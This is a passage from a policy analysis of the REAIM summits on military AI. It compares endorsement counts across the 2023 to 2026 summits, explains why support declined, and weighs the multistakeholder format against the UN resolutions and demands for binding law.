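4. Establish a permanent dialogue that includes states, industry and civil society, which could start from a yearly REAIM meeting.
5. Create a central network of experts to help states that need knowledge and skills.

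Governments took up some of these recommendations in Coruña. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, finds the first and third in the Pathways to Action but not the other three. It says these were left out because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals and governments are wary of paying for new platforms. Two of the three would have given people outside government a permanent place in the discussion. States decided whether to make the format permanent, and the commission could only advise them.

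The Pathways to Action describes REAIM as a "State-led, multistakeholder initiative". Four of its paragraphs cover engagement with industry, academia and civil society. The endorsers promise to raise awareness of the three summit documents among their industries, and they invite companies to deal early with problems in how people interact with AI systems. They also want future hosts to work with industry on practical guidance. None of the four paragraphs mentions civil society by name, although the heading above them does.

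### Who endorsed the documents

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023) lists the 2023 supporters and refers only to "listed countries". The Dutch press release credited the Call to Action to "the participating countries and other stakeholders", but then pointed readers to a country list. For the Seoul summit, the South Korean foreign ministry counted only states. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) names 45 states as supporters of the Pathways to Action. The hosts did not count any companies or NGOs that may have formally joined one of the texts.

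Counts of the governments that endorsed the Call to Action conflict most for 2023. Hoekstra said in his closing speech that more than 60 countries had already endorsed it, and Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* also put the number above 60. A month later, Just Security counted 57. The ministers wrote "more than 50" in June, and the Global Commission later gave 58. The last three figures are compatible with each other, but not with Hoekstra's.

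Courthouse News reported that twenty attending nations had not signed by the end of the summit. Subtracting twenty from 80 delegations gives 60. Hoekstra's higher figure may have been a rough total of this kind, although nobody has explained the difference. The best estimate is that 57 or 58 nations signed.

The 2024 figures are easier to reconcile. South Korea announced 61 endorsers at the close of the summit, and the commission counted 63 a year later, so two more states probably joined afterward. The 2026 number also grew. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), gives 35 at the close on 5 February. RSIS reported 40 three weeks later, and Spain's undated list has 45.

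| Summit | Date of count | Endorsing states | Source | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague | 16 February 2023 | More than 60 | Hoekstra | Yes | Yes |
| The Hague | March 2023 | 57 | Just Security | Yes | Yes |
| The Hague | 23 June 2023 | More than 50 | Tweede Kamer | Yes | Yes |
| The Hague | September 2025 | 58 | GC REAIM | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul | 10 September 2024 | 61 | South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Yes | No |
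| Seoul | September 2025 | 63 | GC REAIM | Yes | No |
| A Coruña | 5 February 2026 | 35 | Dawn | No | No |
| A Coruña | 26 February 2026 | 40 | RSIS | No | No |
| A Coruña | Later in 2026 | 45 | Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | No | No |

Attendance did not fall in the same way. Governments were still willing to come, but many no longer wanted to endorse the result. About seven in ten of the governments at the 2023 summit endorsed the text, and about two in three did in 2024. In A Coruña, 85 states attended and only 41 per cent of that number had endorsed by the close. The later figure of 45 endorsements is equivalent to little more than half.

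China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023, according to the Dutch ministers, Lee and Courthouse News. The Reuters report in Dawn wrongly suggests that China supported neither the Call to Action nor the later Blueprint. In Seoul, China sent a delegation and joined the ministers' dialogue but declined to endorse the Blueprint, as did about 30 governments at the summit.

India, Brazil and South Africa attended the first summit in 2023 without endorsing its Call to Action, and none of them is on Spain's list of endorsers for 2026. Austria, a leading supporter of a treaty on autonomous weapons, did not endorse the Call to Action either, but it has endorsed the Pathways to Action.

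### Why support fell in 2026

Several attendees and delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe, and uncertainty about their relations in the coming months and years, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS also mentions the dispute over Greenland, worsening relations between the United States and China, and the summit's delay from 2025, which reduced the process's momentum. Poland and the three Baltic states, which depend heavily on American protection, are missing from Spain's list. Their absence fits the transatlantic explanation but does not prove it.

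A different explanation is that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text, according to Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process. The Pathways to Action covers, for example, audit trails, testing requirements in procurement and training before operational use. In 2024, her colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli had warned that going "too fast, too soon" could put many countries off. Brekelmans called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", since governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

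None of these reasons concerns the presence of companies, academics or NGOs. The evidence is limited, because most of it comes from people at the summit and the Reuters report contains no explanation from Washington or Beijing. The closest thing to an objection to the forum itself came in 2023, when China recommended working through the UN. But China endorsed the Call to Action at that year's summit, including its commitment to a multistakeholder dialogue, so the format was evidently not enough to keep it away.

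## How did the hosts defend the format, and does the defence hold?

The Dutch and South Korean governments defended REAIM as a place to develop ideas, while leaving formal decisions on weapons to the forums where states negotiate. In 2024 they also took military AI to the UN General Assembly, where they again made room for companies, academics and NGOs. Their defence holds against the complaint that outsiders might take decisions away from states, but it is weaker against the warning that industry could influence those decisions. The hosts also hoped that open discussion would win broad support for common rules, but so far the UN has come closer to winning it than the summits have.

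### The case the hosts made

In their June 2023 letter to the Tweede Kamer, Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote that REAIM was broader than the CCW expert group's mandate because it also dealt with data analysis, decision support and surveillance. On autonomous weapons, they said, it offered no alternative platform for formal consultation or decisions. The ministers ultimately wanted international agreements on military AI, based on existing law, and considered a broad global dialogue essential for getting there.

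A wider subject does not in itself require including companies and NGOs. To justify their presence, the ministers said the open approach had spread knowledge, increased contact between different groups and given them a shared picture of what military AI could do and where it could go wrong. They gave no example of something governments had learned only because outsiders took part.

Hoekstra had suggested a more principled reason in his closing speech in The Hague, saying that the effort differed from traditional arms control and that AI was "much more about risk management". He did not develop the contrast, but it could support an open format. Governments can limit missiles by counting them, but the danger of targeting software depends more on its training data, its testing and how officers use it, and developers know a great deal about the first two. The contrast fits only part of the subject,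 however, because the Dutch government was also seeking an international ban on autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, which is traditional arms control.

The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' internal memo of 21 April 2023, *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans*, argues more bluntly that binding agreements on autonomous weapons and other military AI make sense only if enough countries support them. The memo lists this among the points in the draft letter to parliament, but the letter that Hoekstra and Ollongren sent in June does not include it. The memo does not specify how many countries would be enough, or whether their number matters more than their military power.

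By December 2025 the Dutch government was more pessimistic about rules. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, defence minister Brekelmans and foreign minister David van Weel wrote that diverging geopolitical interests limited the prospects for international norms, and that AI's mix of civilian and military uses and the speed of its development made regulation even harder. The Netherlands was bringing stakeholders together to share knowledge and shape frameworks, which the ministers believed built trust and strengthened the Dutch and European position. They called the talks on autonomous weapons and those on military AI "separate and complementary". Dutch ministers had presented dialogue mainly as the route to regulation in 2023, but now they also presented it as useful while regulation was out of reach.

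Brekelmans explained the trade-off to a committee of the Tweede Kamer on 28 January 2026, a week before the A Coruña summit. If the leading countries moved too fast, he said, others would drop out. A small group of progressive countries could easily put something on paper, but the players who really mattered would ignore it. He expected adversaries to break any rules, but said rules would at least let other governments confront them and perhaps impose sanctions. When a Christian Democrat MP asked whether he wanted something like a Geneva Convention for AI, Brekelmans said that further agreements would be very welcome but that things had not got that far.

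The summit went badly by Brekelmans's own standard, since neither the United States nor China endorsed its text, but his speech there was upbeat. In *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, Brekelmans (2026) called for a "multi-stakeholder network of expertise" that would connect armed forces and ministries with industry, civil society and academia, and insisted that regulation be practical. He also presented the UN resolutions on military AI as a result of the summits. To show momentum, he compared the 50-odd endorsers of the Call to Action with the "more than 90 participants" in Seoul. The comparison makes support appear to have grown sharply, but about 60 governments endorsed each text.

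### The resolutions at the UN

The Netherlands and South Korea submitted their first resolution on military AI to the First Committee in 2024. The committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The General Assembly then adopted it as resolution 79/239, by 159 votes to 2 with five abstentions, according to HCSS.

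In the resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, and to invite views from civil society, scientists and industry. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025) reproduces the replies, which came from 31 states, the European Union, a dozen civil society groups and one company, Microsoft. NGOs evidently thought the invitation worth answering, but most companies did not, though dozens of firms and research bodies had attended the summits, where they could also meet potential customers.

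Both hosts defended REAIM in their replies, calling it an incubator. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *National contribution to SG report* (2025) asks for governance that is "flexible, inclusive and realistic". Inclusive meant actively involving states, knowledge institutions, civil society and industry, while realistic meant allowing for governments' different views on regulation and not hampering their ability to innovate.

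South Korea argued in its submission to the United Nations that the private sector drives AI innovation and that future governance must therefore involve industry, academia and civil society. It made this argument more clearly there than its ministers had at the summits. South Korea also thought it was too early to create binding instruments before governments agreed on what responsible military AI is. It said that REAIM, the UN talks, the CCW expert group and the Political Declaration reinforce one another.

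The two governments returned to the First Committee in 2025 and proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80* (2025) praised the "multistakeholder character" of the Secretary-General's report and said that the exchanges should be open to all stakeholders for the same reason. On the day of the vote, the Dutch delegation recommended moving step by step, because some states were ready to act quickly while others were still working out a national approach. "We do not presume a fixed endpoint", the delegate said, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

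That vote took place on 6 November 2025; Just Security wrongly dates it to October. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the committee approved the text by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it in December by 167 votes to 5. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China voted in favour. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution, but its delegation now warned of a global regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

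Resolution 80/58 opened the Geneva exchanges of 15 to 17 June 2026 to the "full participation" of academia, civil society and industry as well as states, according to the text reproduced by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first gathering of states and NGOs on this subject under UN auspices. Participants discussed systems already in use, such as the Maven Smart System, which helped US forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Their proposals ranged from a legal ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. They reached no consensus on these, but largely agreed that more consultations would help.

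South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states use the following months to prepare next steps for the General Assembly. On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a resolution for structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, where states are due to discuss what policy outcomes they want, according to SIPRI. After two years of UN resolutions, governments have agreed to continue the talks but have not agreed on what they should produce.

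### Russia and the charge of a narrow group

Russia is the harshest critic of REAIM among governments. In its 2025 submission to the United Nations, it described the summits as "non-inclusive" events run by a group of Western states, and said the summits' documents ignored other views and could not serve as a basis for further work. Just Security reports that at the Geneva exchanges a year later, Russia called the process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions.

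The hosts have a good answer to the claim that REAIM is a Western project. South Korea, Singapore and Kenya have all helped to host it. According to UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands worked with France, Kenya and Pakistan on five regional consultations before the A Coruña summit. One was in Islamabad and another in Nairobi. China also endorsed the first outcome document.

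But the hosts left Russia out, so the summit cannot produce rules that the Russian government feels any duty to follow. The Dutch MP Erkens pointed out in the January 2026 debate in the Tweede Kamer that Russian and Ukrainian forces both use AI to guide loitering munitions in the last phase of an attack, when jamming would otherwise stop them. Iran and Belarus also had doubts. Iran told the First Committee that the notion of "responsible application" was ambiguous and selective, and Belarus wanted to keep the discussion in existing bodies such as the CCW.

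An invitation would probably not have changed Russia's position. It had a vote in the General Assembly and used it against both Dutch and Korean resolutions. In its 2025 explanation of vote, recorded by UN Transcripts, Russia also said that endorsing the participation of NGOs, academia and business was counterproductive. It prefers the CCW expert group and the UN Disarmament Commission, which both work by consensus, so it could block any result there. Russia's complaint about exclusion has some merit, but it objects just as much to the subject matter and to who else was invited.

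### Who decides and who influences the decision

Many governments that replied to the Secretary-General wanted future talks to include civil society, scientists and industry. The summary in the UN report adds that decisions should remain "the sole prerogative of States". This condition does not count against REAIM, because only governments agreed the summit texts. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) puts "State-led" before "multistakeholder" and describes the summits as a place to "incubate and nurture ideas" for parallel initiatives.

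If outsiders only advise, the format falls short of what the Dutch government wanted in 2021, which was agreements with companies and other groups as well as among states. The hosts also have to show that the advice makes a difference, and they have published little evidence of that.

Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun, in their November 2026 essay for SIPRI, warn of the opposite problem, that outsiders with no vote may still have too much influence. They accept that industry can keep rules technically realistic and help carry them out, but they worry about regulatory capture, in which a company's involvement turns into undue influence over policies, norms and standards. They argue that formal control over a decision does not guarantee its independence, and that officials have to set the terms on which companies take part and engage with them from a position of "informed authority".

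This objection is harder for the hosts to answer, because one of their main reasons for the format counts against them. Hoekstra admitted in The Hague that politicians knew less about AI than anyone else present. People who know little about a technology need expert advice, but they are poorly equipped to notice when the advice serves the adviser. Neither the Dutch letters of 2023 and 2025 nor the Dutch submission to the UN contains a safeguard against this, such as a requirement for companies to disclose their commercial interests.

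One could reply that the mix of participants is a safeguard. A campaigner or independent engineer in the same session can contradict a manufacturer, which is less likely when the manufacturer lobbies a ministry in private. Keeping companies out of negotiations does not stop that lobbying. But the argument works only if critics have comparable access. In Seoul, companies had an exhibition in the lobby, while campaigners had speaking slots.

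There is no clear case of a company shaping a REAIM text to suit its interests. The documents contain language that suits industry, such as the Blueprint's assurance about innovation. But in 2019, before it planned a summit on AI, the Dutch government had already opposed rules that might hold back civilian technology. The risk that SIPRI describes is real, and it also applies to the UN talks, which now invite industry.

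### The demand for binding law

Human rights and disarmament groups object instead that voluntary texts are too weak for decisions about life and death. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* repeats the campaign's call for new international law to ensure human control over the use of force. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026), published during the Geneva exchanges, calls for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and a moratorium on all AI systems for the use of force, including decision support, until international rules and safeguards exist. The group also wants companies to stop supplying these systems in the meantime, a far stronger demand than the Call to Action places on them.

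The hosts' best reply, made in the April 2023 memo, is that binding rules need enough support to be worth having. Events in the CCW seem to support this. Only states negotiate there, yet the Associated Press reported that their November 2026 conference ended without a firm commitment. REAIM did not draw Russia and the United States away from a treaty they would otherwise have accepted.

Campaigners can answer that a treaty does not need every state to join. The nuclear ban treaty had 74 parties in October 2025, none of them nuclear-armed. It has not removed any warheads, but its supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time. A treaty on autonomous weapons could attract many more states. In December 2025, 164 states voted for a United Nations resolution that urged the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations".

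The Dutch position also rests on the prediction that broad dialogue would gradually produce the support that binding rules require. Among the major military powers, support has instead shrunk, with REAIM losing first China's endorsement and then that of the United States. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described binding rules after A Coruña as "still a pipe dream". Geopolitics probably explains more of the lost support than the format does. But a government that postpones binding law until enough countries agree should be able to say what it will do if they never agree, and the Dutch and South Korean governments have not.

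### What the UN talks mean for REAIM

The hosts partly conceded that military AI belongs in a universal forum of states when they went to the General Assembly. The summits could not give them the standing that comes from a vote open to every UN member. China, which declined to endorse the last two REAIM texts, voted for the 2025 resolution and supported a new UN process at the Geneva exchanges. Just Security found that most states there wanted such a process, and that many favoured an open-ended working group, in which any UN member can take part. The Secretary-General had recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" a year earlier.

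The resolution won the votes of 167 states, while only 35 had endorsed the Pathways to Action when the summit closed, a figure that later rose to 45. The two counts are not quite comparable, because a vote for three days of talks commits a government to almost nothing, while endorsing the Pathways meant publicly supporting specific practices such as audit trails and testing. Some of the 167 would surely hesitate to support a similar UN text.

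The hosts have consistently described the two tracks as complementary, and the order of events supports them. They said in 2023 that formal decisions on autonomous weapons belonged elsewhere. According to HCSS, the 2024 resolution drew on the results of the first two summits, so ideas did move from REAIM to the UN as the hosts had intended. The summits may also give other states a way to keep talking to the United States, which stayed away from the Geneva exchanges and rejects a UN role in governing AI. Just Security notes that it has not rejected REAIM in the same way.

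The hosts maintained that states should not be the only participants, and wrote companies, academics and NGOs into both UN resolutions over Russia's objection. South Korea also paid for a series of UN dialogues in 2025 where governments could meet researchers, industry and civil society. UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025* describes these meetings. Much of what made REAIM unusual in 2023 is now normal at the UN.

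That success makes REAIM easier to replace. In October 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research announced its own forum for "actors from every relevant sector", along with voluntary guidelines for companies. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), the institute's director, Robin Geiss, told reporters that companies' design decisions determine whether military AI is reliable and can operate within the law. The Dutch had given much the same reason for inviting industry to The Hague.

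The Nairobi summit in April 2027 will fall in the same year as the first of the new UN dialogues, and Just Security warns that governments of every size already struggle to keep up with the number of UN working groups. It suggests that REAIM could still give countries in the global south direct access to the people who build the technology, which they lack elsewhere.
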